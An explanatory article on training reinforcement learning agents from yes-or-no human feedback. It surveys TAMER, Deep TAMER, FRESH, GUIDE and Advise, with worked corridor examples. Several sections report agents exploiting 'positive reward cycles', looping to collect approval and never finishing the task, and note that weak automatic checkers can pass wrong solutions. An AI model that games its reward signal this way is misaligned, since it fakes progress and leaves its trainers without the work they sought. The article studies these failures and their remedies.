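# Training Agents on Yes-or-No Human Feedback in Simulation Before Deployment

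## An agent, a simulator and a person who answers yes or no

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to make a series of choices. In the standard form, a programmer writes a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each step the agent takes, and the agent changes its behaviour to collect as much reward as possible. A video game's score can serve as the reward, but most tasks have no ready-made equivalent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The programmer would have to write the reward as a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear how to make that formula agree with what a person would call a clean table.

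A person can look at a table and tell whether it is clean. Training on yes-or-no feedback relies on this kind of judgement. A trainer watches the agent work in a software simulation, where its actions don't affect the outside world, and answers yes or no to whether what it does is good. An algorithm then uses these answers to adjust the agent's behaviour.

Training usually starts in the simulator, where the agent can fail thousands of times with few consequences while the trainer, or a program standing in for them, judges its actions. Developers then stop the learning and test the agent in situations it has not encountered before releasing it to users, whose own approval and disapproval may be used for further training. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical household robot that has learned general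 skills in simulation and must then learn where its new owners want things put away.

### States, actions and value

A corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, is enough to illustrate the basic terms. The agent starts in cell 1, and the goal is cell 5. At each step the agent moves one cell left or right, except that a step left from cell 1 leaves it in place.

The *state* is the information about the surroundings that matters for the agent's decision, here the number of the cell. The *actions* are right and left. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The choice may involve chance, so *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) defines a policy as a probability for each action in each state. An *episode* is one run of the task from start to finish, and a *trajectory*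 is the record of its states and actions.

Suppose for the moment that somebody has written a reward function for the corridor: 1 for entering cell 5 and 0 for every other step. The agent then aims for the largest possible sum

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward for the next step, r₂ the reward for the step after it, and so on. The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later reward counts against immediate reward. The *value* of a state under a policy is the sum the agent can expect from that state onward if it keeps to the policy. With γ = 0.9 and a policy of always stepping right, cell 4 has a value of 1, cell 3 of 0.9, cell 2 of 0.81 and cell 1 of 0.729. The values rise toward the goal and so point the way to it. With γ = 0 every cell except cell 4 would have a value of 0, and an agent in cell 1 would have no reason to prefer right to left. With γ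 = 1 all four values would be 1 and a detour would cost nothing.

The *advantage* of an action is how much better it is than what the current policy would do on average in that state. Stepping left from cell 3 and then always right gives a return of 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, while following the policy gives 0.9, so the advantage of stepping left is −0.171.

Now a trainer replaces the reward function. The trainer says yes to each step to the right and is silent otherwise, and the software stores a yes as 1 and silence as 0. The agent gets no score at the goal and no explanation. The problem is to find a policy the trainer would approve of from these ones and zeros alone, and from only a few of them. Christiano and colleagues point out that modern reinforcement learning needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is far too much for a person to judge step by step.

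A 1 from the trainer in the corridor means approval of a step, whereas the reward function above rewarded arrival. Because the 1 still looks like a reward, the designer of the algorithm has to decide whether to add up the yeses like points or treat each one as feedback on a single choice.

### Where the answer falls

A trainer can judge a single action, a segment of several consecutive steps, or a whole episode. For example, an agent might move right, left, and then right four times, reaching the goal in six steps when four would do. A trainer who judges each action says yes to the five moves right and stays silent on the move left, so the mistake is easy to identify. A trainer who judges the first three steps as a segment has to give one answer for two good moves and a bad one. A trainer who judges the whole episode will probably say yes because the agent reached the goal, and that yes also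 covers the move left. *Credit assignment* means working out which earlier actions a piece of feedback refers to, and it tends to get harder as the stretch of behaviour gets longer.

Judging longer stretches also has benefits, because the trainer answers less often and sees more of what an action led to. Christiano and colleagues had trainers compare pieces of behaviour two at a time. They found that people compared clips of one to two seconds nearly as fast as single states, and that the clips were significantly more useful for learning. For an agent built on a language model, a program that generates text, it is often natural to ask whether the agent solved the whole task, which means judging the episode.

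The designer must also decide whether silence counts for or against the agent. In the corridor it means disapproval, because the trainer speaks whenever the agent steps right. Metz and colleagues note that when feedback is optional, a designer can read silence as agreement. They add that an optional thumbs up or down on a chatbot's reply probably signals a strong opinion, since most people would not bother otherwise.

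### Yes or no among other kinds of feedback

Metz and colleagues surveyed 141 papers and sorted human feedback along nine dimensions. Two of these mainly distinguish binary feedback from other kinds: how many answers the person can choose from, and whether the answer concerns one piece of behaviour or compares several. In binary feedback, the person chooses between two answers about one piece of behaviour. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) writes this as a function from the behaviour to the set {−1, 1}. It writes a rating the same way, but with a larger set, such as the whole numbers from 1 to 10.

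Yes-or-no feedback differs from pairwise comparison, as the corridor example shows. The two can be confused because a comparison also has two possible answers, this one or that one, so some authors call comparisons "binary preferences".

| Feedback | In the corridor | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Binary feedback | Yes to a step right, silence at a step left | How good the step was |
| Pairwise comparison | "This run was better than that one" | Whether either run was any good |
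| Graded rating | Bad, neutral or good, or a mark from 1 to 10 | Why the run earned its mark |
| Demonstration | The trainer steers the agent from cell 1 to cell 5 | How much worse the other routes are |
| Automatic check | A program returns 1 if the agent reached cell 5 and 0 if it did not | Everything the program does not test |

The gap in the comparison row matters in practice. White, Wu and colleagues (2023) observe in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* that a person who sees two poor attempts can pick the better one but cannot say that both are bad. An agent that learns only from such choices may settle on behaviour that is better than its earlier attempts but still far from what the person wanted.

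Demonstrations avoid that problem, but the trainer must be able to do the task. Zhang and colleagues compare a trainer who gives feedback to a sports coach, whose comments help a professional athlete even though the coach could not perform at the athlete's level. The comparison applies even more strongly to machines that are nothing like a human body, because someone who doesn't know how to control a dozen robot joints at once can still see that the robot has fallen over.

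Automatic checks most resemble binary feedback, because a checker also returns a 0 or a 1. This method is called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, and developers have used it to train language models such as DeepSeek-R1. It applies wherever software can establish correctness. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists unit tests for code, proof checking for formal logic and the result of a game. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, attributes the difficulty of using human judges to their noise and disagreements. A checker is nearly deterministic, and the hard part is instead finding the rare response that passes among a vast number that fail. A checker can also pass a wrong solution if its tests are weak, and it usually captures only a narrow notion of quality. The review treats the two methods as complementary, which seems right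 because a unit test can't check some qualities, such as whether a host was polite.

### What one bit buys and what it leaves out

The case for yes-or-no feedback is largely that it saves the trainer time. White and colleagues recruited 20 people who had never seen the simulated robots. Each person spent 30 minutes rating single clips of one to two seconds as good or bad and 30 minutes choosing the better of two such clips, in random order. They made about 14 ratings a minute but only 8.7 comparisons. This difference is less impressive given that each comparison involves two clips, so people got through about 17 clips a minute when comparing. They described rating as less demanding but showed no preference when asked which they liked more. Better evidence comes from how well the agents learned from equal amounts of human time. On the two tasks with a measurable score, the agents that learned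 from good-or-bad ratings did about as well as those that learned from comparisons, or better. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because there were only seven people per task.

The trainer gives up detail for this speed. A yes does not show how good the behaviour was, why it was good, or what would have been better. In an early discussion of teaching machines by reward and punishment, Turing (1950) noted that if the teacher has no other means of communication, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. He gave the example of a child who has to discover the text of a poem by playing Twenty Questions, with a blow for every no.

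In the corridor, the agent chooses between two options in each of four cells, so there are 2⁴ = 16 policies that always do the same thing in the same cell. Four answers, one for each cell, identify the right policy. Suppose instead that the trainer judges whole episodes and says yes only to the direct four-step run. If the agent tries one of the 16 policies at random, a yes identifies the right policy, but a no rules out only one. Because a no is fifteen times as likely as a yes, the average answer gives the agent about a third of a bit of information, well below the one-bit maximum for a yes-or-no answer.

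Letting the person choose from more than two grades sometimes improves training. In a test on a simulated running robot, White and colleagues found that three to seven rating classes worked better than two, but that eight were too many, probably because the person could no longer give each class a stable meaning. This evidence is weak, because the person was one of the researchers and the team did only three training runs for each number of classes. When the same team had software produce the ratings, extra classes helped a simulated walker but hurt a simulated four-legged robot. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, treat labels such as bad, neutral and good as an ordered scale, and report that their method matches or beats earlier rating and comparison methods on simulated robots. A few grades are probably worth having if the trainer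 can use them consistently, but a trainer who cannot loses less than one might expect by answering only yes or no.

### From animal training to interactive agents

The idea comes from animal training. The psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed in 1898 that animals tend to repeat responses that bring satisfaction, and B. F. Skinner later taught pigeons complicated behaviour by rewarding small steps toward it. Turing applied the principle to computers with a "child machine", in which a punishment signal makes the events just before it less likely to recur and a reward signal makes them more likely to. He built one and taught it a few things, but his method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success. Half a century later, several groups borrowed clicker training, in which a trainer clicks at the moment a dog makes the right movement. Yoon, Burke and colleagues (2000), in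 *Interactive Training for Synthetic Characters*, built the technique into software for animated creatures, and *Integrated learning for interactive synthetic characters* describes an animated dog that people could train with it. Kaplan, Oudeyer and Kubinyi (2002), in *Robotic clicker training*, tried it on AIBO, Sony's robot dog. A related patent, *Training of autonomous robots*, explains that someone teaching a robot a complex behaviour faces much the same problems as an animal trainer.

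A community of users trained Cobot, a software agent in the text-based online world LambdaMOO. In *Cobot*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues gave the users one command to reward the agent and another to punish it. Between May and October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 actions on its own initiative and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 people, roughly one for every twenty actions. It learned to match the tastes of users who had clear ones. Its average reward still fell over the five months, in part because tastes drifted and satisfied users stopped sending feedback. Later work often returned to a single attentive trainer. The best-known system of that kind, TAMER, dates from 2009 and learns from a person's positive and negative signals about particular actions. Robohub's *Training a robot via human feedback* (2015) repeats a comparison of this method to training a pet.

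## Reading approval as a reward

The most direct way to use a yes is to count it as a point and have an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm search for the policy with the largest discounted sum of points. The designer only has to add a button for the feedback. Cobot learned roughly this way. In the corridor, however, this method can produce an agent that earns approval on every second step and never reaches the goal.

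### A loop that pays better than finishing

Suppose the agent is in cell 4, next to the goal. If it steps right, it earns one yes and the episode ends, so its total is 1. It could instead step left to cell 3, which earns nothing, and then right to cell 4 again, which earns a yes. If it goes on like this for ever, its total is

0 + γ + 0 + γ³ + 0 + γ⁵ + … = γ / (1 − γ²)

With γ = 0.5 the loop is worth 0.67, so finishing is better. With γ = 0.9 the loop is worth about 4.7, and with γ = 0.99 almost 50. The two options tie when γ = 1 − γ², which gives γ ≈ 0.618. Above that value, the policy with the highest total never enters cell 5, because the agent gets no more yeses after it arrives. The trainer made no mistake, since every yes went to a step in the right direction, and the algorithm correctly maximised the reward it received.

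In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues describe a *positive reward cycle* as a series of actions that brings the learner back to where it started with a net gain in reward. Their example is a dog, Fido, whose owner gives him a biscuit for each step along the path to the house. If Fido only wants biscuits, he will pace up and down the path and never go in.

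The trainer could fix this by saying no to steps in the wrong direction. If a no counts as −p, the loop from cell 4 is worth (γ − p) / (1 − γ²), which is more than finishing is worth whenever p < γ² + γ − 1. A no must therefore weigh at least 0.71 as much as a yes at γ = 0.9, and this minimum rises to 1 as γ approaches 1. A trainer with +1 and −1 keys could prevent the loop in the corridor, but only if they punished steps back about as reliably as they rewarded steps forward.

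People don't seem to do that. Ho and colleagues asked 40 online participants to help train 24 virtual dogs to walk along a garden path to a house without treading on the flowerbeds. Each dog made one move, and the participant responded on a slider that ran from an electric shock through scolding, nothing and praise to a few treats. Participants also judged which mixtures of punishment and reward a dog would find worth having. By those judgments, 36 of the 39 people with usable data gave feedback that contained a positive reward cycle, a loop of moves that earns a dog more reward than punishment. One six-move loop, up the path and back through the flowerbeds, earned a dog 1.20 on average, on a scale where the best single response was worth 1. The punishment for entering the flowerbeds didn't cancel the rewards. One group of 16 people largely rewarded any step that stayed on the path, even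 one away from the house.

These participants judged isolated moves by different dogs, so they never saw a dog exploit the loop and had no reason to correct it. But Ho and colleagues also tested dogs that learned from the feedback, and they report that people still used rewards mainly to signal what was correct.

### Six experiments with generous trainers

Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, had found the same problem in people who trained software agents. Of 46 trainers in two earlier studies, 45 gave more reward than punishment over a session, and one gave equal amounts. Even the eight people whose Tetris agents could not clear ten lines a game gave more reward than punishment. Knox and Stone then ran six experiments on how this bias toward reward affects an agent at different discount factors.

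Knox and Stone began with Mountain Car, a standard test in which a car too weak to drive straight up a hill must rock back and forth to gather speed. From an earlier study they had 19 *reward models*, each fitted to one trainer's answers to predict the answer to a new action. For each model and each of 15 discount factors (γ), an agent practised for 4,000 episodes with the model's predictions as its reward. All 19 models at γ = 1, and 18 of them at γ = 0.99, led to the worst possible result, in which the car fails to reach the hilltop within 400 steps. Yet with every model, the agent collected more predicted approval per episode at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. Knox and Stone watched five of the agents trained at γ = 1, and all five went round in a circuit.

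The 19 trainers had worked with agents that ignored the future, and they might have answered differently if they had seen the circling, so the second experiment used live trainers. Amazon Mechanical Turk workers taught a simulated robot to cross a 30-cell maze whose shortest route took 19 moves. They had one key for +1 and another for −1. The agent used a discount factor of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1, and the software revised its plan about 40 times per move so that slow learning could not explain a failure. Training stopped after five arrivals or 300 moves.

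Success fell as the discount factor rose. The difference between γ = 0 and γ = 1 was strongly significant (p = 0.0006), even though the 42 trainers were split into groups of only seven to ten per setting. The evidence for a difference between 0 and 0.9 was weaker (p = 0.03), and agents at 0.7 did not do significantly worse than those at 0. Of the 42 trainers, 35 gave feedback that contained at least one positive reward cycle.

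The trainers adapted to some extent. At γ = 0 all of them gave more reward than punishment, whereas at 0.99 and 1 most gave more punishment. The agents that never reached the goal had received the most favourable feedback, which the idea of a cycle helps explain. More punishment did not guarantee success, because half of the trainers who gave mainly negative feedback still left a cycle in place.

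The third experiment changed the task instead of the trainer. When the robot reached the goal, the software put it back at the start and let it keep collecting reward. In the corridor, entering cell 5 would then lead to cell 1. Always stepping right would earn a yes at every step, or 1 / (1 − γ) in total, and the loop between cells 3 and 4 would earn less than half as much at any discount factor below 1. The maze results agreed with this reasoning. Among 107 new trainers, success was about equally common at every discount factor below 1, and slightly more common at 0.99.

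This remedy worked well because the planner could update all 30 cells many times per move, which is not feasible in a large task. In a fourth experiment, Knox and Stone replaced this planner with one that mostly examined paths near the robot. At γ = 0.99, the median number of moves before the first arrival rose from 70 to 250. The robot probably took longer because nearby cells had already earned approval while distant ones still had a value of zero, so it stayed nearby.

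A fifth experiment used Mountain Car again, this time as a continuing task. This reduced the number of steps per episode by about 153 at a discount factor (γ) of 0.99, but performance still dropped steadily once γ passed 0.7. The sixth experiment, which had 59 trainers, added a pit to the maze that was closer to the start than the goal was. The thorough planner in the continuing task again did best. When episodes ended at the goal or the pit, however, the weaker planner did better than the thorough one, presumably because it was worse at finding the cycles.

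Knox and Stone conclude that an agent should either ignore future reward or treat the task as one that never ends. For current applications they recommend ignoring future reward, because thorough planning isn't feasible in large tasks. Designers had already been discounting future reward more heavily than usual, without explaining why. Cobot used a discount factor of 0.7 and several later systems used 0.75 or 0.9, whereas values below 0.9 are rare when a programmer writes the reward. TAMER set the discount factor to 0, which ignores future reward entirely.

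### How TAMER learns

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). It starts from the observation that an attentive trainer has already thought about the future. A trainer says yes to a step to the right in the corridor because that step leads to the goal. The agent therefore doesn't need to add up later rewards. It can treat the yes as a label on what it has just done and learn by *supervised learning*, which fits a function to labelled examples.

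The agent keeps a reward model, which Knox and Stone write as Ĥ(s, a), for the feedback it expects after action a in state s. In their experiments the model is a weighted sum,

Ĥ(s, a) = w · φ(s, a)

where φ(s, a) is a list of numbers describing the state and action, and w is a list of weights that the agent learns. In the corridor, φ could simply have one entry for each combination of cell and direction.

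When the trainer presses a key, the software records the value h, for example +1 or −1, and has to work out which action it refers to. This is easy in a slow task, but in Mountain Car the agent acts about every 0.15 seconds, so the action is several steps old by the time the trainer reacts. TAMER therefore assumes a *delay distribution* f for how long people take to respond. Each action's credit cᵢ is the probability that the feedback was meant for it, which is the area under f over the period when that action was under way. The credits add up to 1.

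For Mountain Car, Knox and Stone assumed that any delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely. They ruled out shorter delays because they assumed, based on a psychologist's measurements of response times in visual search, that people can't react that fast. Suppose the corridor agent also moves every 0.15 seconds and has just taken four steps right when a yes arrives. The latest step, from cell 4, gets no credit because it is too recent to have caused the yes. The step from cell 3 gets 0.25, and the steps from cells 2 and 1 get 0.375 each.

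The agent then compares the feedback with its credit-weighted prediction and corrects the weights:

error = h − w · Σ cᵢφᵢ

w ← w + α × error × Σ cᵢφᵢ

Here φᵢ describes the i-th recent action, and the step size α sets how far one answer moves the weights. If all weights start at 0 and α is 0.2, the yes in the example has an error of 1 and raises the prediction for stepping right by 0.05 in cell 3 and by 0.075 in each of cells 2 and 1. Each further yes raises these predictions by less as they approach the trainer's actual feedback.

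The agent picks the action with the highest Ĥ(s, a) in its current state and looks no further ahead. In cell 4, stepping right has a positive prediction and stepping left has a prediction of 0, so the agent steps right and finishes. It has no separate mechanism for trying new things. If the trainer keeps saying no to an action, the prediction for that action eventually falls below another's, and the agent switches. The original version doesn't update when the trainer is silent, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention or may already be satisfied. In the corridor, silence means disapproval, but an agent that ignores silence can still learn from the yeses alone.

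Knox and Stone tested TAMER on two tasks with opposite difficulties. Tetris has an enormous number of states, but the agent makes less than one decision per second, so the trainer can judge each placement and TAMER needs no delay distribution. Nine people trained Tetris agents. By the third game the agents cleared 65.89 lines on average, while a comparable learner without a trainer cleared about 5 at that point and took 120 games to reach 50. Other programs eventually overtook TAMER and cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but they needed thousands of games and learned almost nothing in the first hundred. Most trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they thought they could not improve the agent further.

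In Mountain Car, 19 people each trained three agents, the first as practice, for 20 episodes. Knox and Stone compared these agents with two versions of Sarsa, an algorithm that learned from the task's own reward. They had carefully tuned one version to do well over 3 episodes and the other over 20. On average, the human-trained agents did better than the 3-episode version throughout. They beat the 20-episode version for the first five episodes and were about level with it after that, though the five worst trainers' agents did somewhat worse than it. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen. This supports the claim that the method needs no technical skill, but four people is a very small sample.

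### What short-sightedness buys and what it costs

Setting the discount factor to 0 removes the positive reward cycle, since the agent gives no weight to a yes it might earn later. It also makes learning much easier, because the reward model is already the value function and the agent doesn't have to work out how approval in one state affects the value of another. A single answer can change what the agent does next, so the trainer quickly sees whether the feedback has had an effect.

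The drawback is that the trainer has to teach the whole route. The agent learns which action the trainer approves of in each situation, but not what the actions are for. Knox and Stone tested this by placing each successful agent from the continuing maze experiment in ten cells off the best route, some of which it may never have visited. Of the 19 agents with a discount factor of 0.99, 18 reached the goal from all ten cells, and agents with lower discount factors did so less often. This could partly be because some agents wandered more widely during training.

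In the other, more telling test, Knox and Stone blocked the best route near the goal, so that the agent had to find a way round. Nine of the 19 agents with a discount factor of 0.99 succeeded, against one of 14 at 0.9 and none below that. The result at 0.99 is hardly robust, but it suggests that the far-sighted agents had learned something about where the goal was. In the corridor, a short-sighted agent that has learned to move right in four cells would likewise fail to find the goal if somebody moved it.

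A designer thus has to choose between an agent that needs supervision at every step and one that may find a better route than the trainer had in mind, but may also get stuck in a loop. The first seems safer for short sessions with one person and a fixed task. The second is attractive when the environment will change after training, but it needs some protection against loops.

### From descriptions to images

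TAMER's weighted sum depends on someone choosing a good description of the state. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaces the sum with a neural network that works from the screen image. The team tested it on the Atari game Bowling, where two successive screens amount to 51,200 numbers. An ordinary training session yields far too few answers to fit a large network from scratch, so the team first trained part of the network to compress screens to 100 numbers, using images from random play in the simulator and no human feedback. They then needed the trainer's answers only to fit a small network on top.

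Two further changes made better use of each answer. Deep TAMER stores all feedback and learns from it repeatedly, with an update every 10 steps, whereas trainers responded about once every 25. It also divides credit differently. In TAMER several recent actions share one yes, and their weighted predictions together have to match it. In Deep TAMER each recent action counts as a separate example of a yes, with the loss

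w × [Ĥ(s, a) − h]²

where w is now the probability that the feedback was meant for that action. The network tries hardest to match the feedback on the actions that most probably caused it.

Nine people each practised for ten minutes and then trained an agent for 15 minutes. On average, the agents passed their trainers' scores after seven minutes and a professional game tester's score by the end. Six of the nine agents ended up better than their trainers. Nine other people used the original TAMER on the same images and made no progress. Deep reinforcement learning programs of the time scored between 35 and 70 out of 270 even after days of training. The result shows that a trainer's judgement can be useful even when the trainer lacks skill, but it comes from a single game with only four actions.

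Bowling also showed how much the delay depends on the task. Trainers tended to respond two to four seconds after the throw, once the pins had fallen. Warnell and colleagues got better results from a delay distribution that spread credit evenly up to four seconds than from a curve that Knox and Stone had suggested, which peaks well below one second. The even distribution gives just over half of its credit to actions more than two seconds old, while the curve gives them less than 2 per cent. Reaction time sets only the minimum delay. The rest depends on when the consequences of an action become visible, which a designer has to find out for each task.

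In *FRESH*, Xiao, Clark and colleagues (2020) avoided the timing problem by showing people recordings of past play, slowed down if necessary. Viewers mark actions as good or bad. They can also mark states, so they can label a sensible move as good and the hopeless position it was made in as bad. They may answer that they cannot tell, or skip the rest of a recording. A neural network learns from these labels to predict labels for screens nobody has judged. It has ten output branches for actions and ten for states, each fitted to a different sample of the labels. When the branches disagree too much, the software ignores the prediction.

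Unlike TAMER, FRESH adds the predicted approval to the game's own score:

r = rₑ + 0.2 rₐ + 0.1 rₛ

Here rₑ is the reward from the game. The bonus rₐ is 1 if the agent takes the action that the network confidently predicts to be best, and the bonus rₛ is 1 if the network confidently predicts that the next state is good. Otherwise each bonus is 0. A standard algorithm then maximises the discounted sum of rewards, so the agent again takes future rewards into account.

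Reading approval as a reward brought back the positive reward cycle. Early in training, the agents could get stuck collecting bonuses in one place. The people labelling the recordings gave only about one good for every five bads, but a bad reduces a bonus to 0 and never makes it negative, so a loop with some good steps still earns a positive total. Xiao and colleagues solved this in their two games by penalizing the agent whenever the screen barely changed from one step to the next, but that wouldn't catch an agent that circles through very different screens. They suggest a more general remedy from earlier work on hand-written rewards, in which each state has a score and the agent's reward for moving is the change in score. Stepping back then loses the reward gained by stepping forward, so going in a loop gains nothing.

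In Bowling, FRESH averaged 187 points, 21.4 per cent more than a human expert and slightly more than Deep TAMER's score of about 180. In Skiing, it matched the expert. An agent with only the labels on actions did almost as well as one with labels on both actions and states, while labels on states alone were not enough. A version with one branch instead of ten scored below the human expert.

### GUIDE and Pref-GUIDE

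*GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) returned to live feedback but replaced the yes-or-no answer with a scale. Trainers move a mouse up and down the scale as they watch, which gives the agent a value between −1 and 1 at every step. The team argues that choosing the right key distracts people and that having only two or three options loses information. Continuous feedback also simplifies the timing, because the software can shift all of it back by a fixed delay, two seconds in a bowling game and one second in two maze games. The researchers chose these delays by testing the system on themselves.

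GUIDE adds the feedback to the reward from the environment and uses a discount factor of 0.99. In its maze games, the agent loses 1 point for every step and gains 10 for reaching its target. On those numbers, even constant full approval only cancels the step penalty, so the agent gains nothing by walking in circles. Without the penalty, adding feedback to the reward with such a high discount factor ought to encourage circling. The step penalty serves the same purpose as Xiao and colleagues' penalty for standing still.

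Fifty people with no experience of the tasks trained agents for ten minutes. A network that had learned to imitate each person's feedback then provided the feedback for another ten. In the maze games, the agents reached a success rate up to 30 percentage points higher than agents that learned from the environment alone. They also did much better than agents trained with a version of Deep TAMER that the team had adapted to these games. The Deep TAMER agents lacked both the finer feedback and the reward from the environment, so this comparison doesn't show that a sliding scale is better than yes or no. In bowling, the simplest of the three tasks, all the methods did about equally well.

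Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, reused the recordings of these 50 trainers to improve the agent's training after the person leaves. They found that a trainer often gave very different scores to nearly identical behaviour at different times. They attribute this to people rewarding an agent for merely exploring at first and later expecting progress. If so, feedback depends partly on how good the agent already is. A network trained to predict the raw scores therefore has to fit contradictory examples.

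Pref-GUIDE therefore compares scores only within windows of five seconds, in which the trainer's standards have little time to change. Each window holds ten short pieces of behaviour and so yields 45 pairs. The piece with the higher score wins, unless the two differ by less than 5 per cent of the scale, in which case the pair counts as a tie. The reward model r then learns to predict the winner, with the probability that A beats B given by

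P(A beats B) = exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B))

A second version trains one such model per person, has all 50 vote on each pair, and uses the share of votes as the label.

The version based on one person beat GUIDE in all three games when Ji and Chen used only the 15 trainers who scored highest on cognitive tests. With all 50 trainers, it fell slightly behind GUIDE in one of the mazes. The voting version did best in both groups, and in the two maze games it beat a detailed reward that experts had written by hand. In bowling, pooling everyone's data in one model worked better than voting, but it worked worse in the mazes, probably because different people's standards conflicted.

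Ji and Chen did not test the method on yes-or-no answers, which would give it fewer usable pairs. Two identical answers in the same window tie, so a window with k yeses and 10 − k noes has only k(10 − k) pairs with a winner. That is at most 25 of the 45 pairs, 9 if the trainer says no once, and none if the trainer approves of everything.

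## Reading approval as a comment on the agent's choices

When a trainer says yes in the corridor, they are commenting on the step the agent has just taken. They might mean that moving right was the correct action in that cell, or only that it was better than what the agent usually does there. Researchers have built learning algorithms on each meaning. None of these algorithms adds up yeses over an episode, so the agent has no special incentive to repeat a loop that collects many of them.

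### A yes as evidence about the right action

In *Policy Shaping*, Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues treat each answer as a noisy label. Their algorithm, Advise, assumes that the trainer knows the right action in every state, but that the answer the agent receives is correct only with probability C. The agent can use a series of answers to work out how likely an action is to be right.

Suppose that in some state the trainer has answered yes to an action y times and no n times, and that the agent started with no opinion, which means a probability of 0.5. If the action is right, each yes was correct and each no was a mistake, so the chance of getting these answers is Cʸ(1 − C)ⁿ. If the action is wrong, the chance is (1 − C)ʸCⁿ. Bayes' rule divides the first number by the sum of the two:

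P(right) = Cʸ(1 − C)ⁿ / [Cʸ(1 − C)ⁿ + (1 − C)ʸCⁿ]

Dividing the top and bottom by Cⁿ(1 − C)ⁿ leaves only the difference D = y − n:

P(right) = Cᴰ / [Cᴰ + (1 − C)ᴰ]

With two more yeses than noes, the probability is 0.94 if C is 0.8, 0.69 if C is 0.6 and 0.5 if C is 0.5. Each extra yes multiplies the odds by C / (1 − C), which is 4 when C is 0.8 and 1.5 when C is 0.6. A trainer with C = 0.6 would therefore need seven more yeses than noes to raise the probability as high as a trainer with C = 0.8 does with two. When C is 0.5, the trainer's answers are no more informative than coin tosses, so no number of them helps.

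Griffith and colleagues also assume that each state has only one right action, so evidence against one action supports the others. In the corridor, a yes to stepping right and a no to stepping left in the same cell therefore count as much as two yeses to stepping right. At C = 0.8, either pair gives a probability of 0.94 that stepping right is the correct action.

The agent also learns from the task's own reward. Griffith and colleagues use an algorithm that keeps a range of plausible values for each action, repeatedly draws a random value for each one, and counts how often each action has the highest value. This gives a second set of probabilities, which Advise multiplies by the ones from feedback and rescales to add up to 1. Suppose the agent's experience so far gives left a probability of 0.7 and right 0.3, while the feedback gives left 0.06 and right 0.94. The products are 0.042 for left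 and 0.282 for right, so the agent steps right with probability 0.87. The more certain source has more influence on the result, and the designer doesn't have to decide how many points in the game a yes is worth.

A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the work, objected that counting labels essentially converts them to values. Zhang and colleagues also list Advise among the methods that treat feedback as reward. They have a point, since D is a running score. But the score belongs to one action in one state, and the agent never adds it to the scores of later states. If an agent goes back and forth between cells 3 and 4, the only effect is that it becomes very confident that it should step right in cell 3.

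### Advise against reward in games and dialogue

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on a 5 × 5 version of Pac-Man with one ghost and a 4 × 4 version of Frogger, in which a frog has to cross a road. Their trainer was an oracle, a program that looked up the right action in a table they had filled in by hand. One rival method, reward shaping, added or subtracted a fixed reward for each answer. Another, action biasing, used the answers only as a bonus when the agent chose its next move.

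When the oracle answered after every move and never made a mistake, Advise did best. On a scale where 0 means no better than an agent without feedback and 1 is the highest possible reward, it scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger. Action biasing scored 0.58 and 0.16, and reward shaping slightly less. The case for Advise is weaker with the kind of feedback a person might give. With an oracle that answered half the time and was right 80 per cent of the time, Advise still led in Frogger, with 0.22 against 0.09 for action biasing, but fell behind in Pac-Man, with 0.13 against 0.25.

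Reward shaping caused loops, a familiar problem with the method. In Frogger, the team had to keep the reward for a yes at 1, because a larger reward could make the agent loop forever when answers were rare or wrong. In Pac-Man, the agent moved back and forth between two neighbouring cells until the ghost chased it away.

The rival methods also had three settings to tune by hand, and the best values depended on the size of the game. When Griffith and colleagues moved to a larger Frogger with 33,360 states and kept the old settings, the rival methods did no better than an agent without feedback, while Advise still helped. Advise has only one setting, the estimate of C, which describes the trainer and doesn't change with the game. The estimate doesn't have to be exact. With a true C of 0.8, an estimate of 0.55 wasted most of the feedback, but an estimate of 1 sped up learning. An estimate of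 1 is generally risky, though, because a single mistaken "no" then gives an action a probability of zero, and the agent may never try it again.

Shah, Hakkani-Tür and Heck, in *Interactive reinforcement learning for task-oriented dialogue management*, compared Advise with treating feedback as a reward, on a task closer to what current assistants do. Their agent helps a user find a restaurant by choosing what to ask or say next. They first trained it on 50 dialogues with a simulated user who never asked it to confirm anything, such as whether a restaurant serves lunch. They then switched to a simulated user who asked such questions and gave feedback of +1 or −1 each time the agent responded to one.

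One version of the agent counted this answer as a reward of 0.5 or −0.5, on top of a reward for completing the task. Two others used the Advise formula, with C set to 0.95 in one and 0.75 in the other. The agent with C = 0.95 quickly learned to handle the new questions, the one with 0.75 took longer, and the one that counted feedback as reward was much slower than either. After 10,000 dialogues, the fastest agent was as accurate on these questions as one that had imitated an expert program in 5,000 dialogues.

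The test suited Advise because the simulated user never gave a wrong answer, so the agent could safely trust it. Shah and colleagues also tried only one size of reward. All three agents completed about the same share of tasks, since the simulated user carried on after a bad reply. The result still shows a drawback of mixing the two signals. When a yes goes into the same total as the reward for finishing, the agent has to separate the effect of the yes from everything else that happened in the dialogue.

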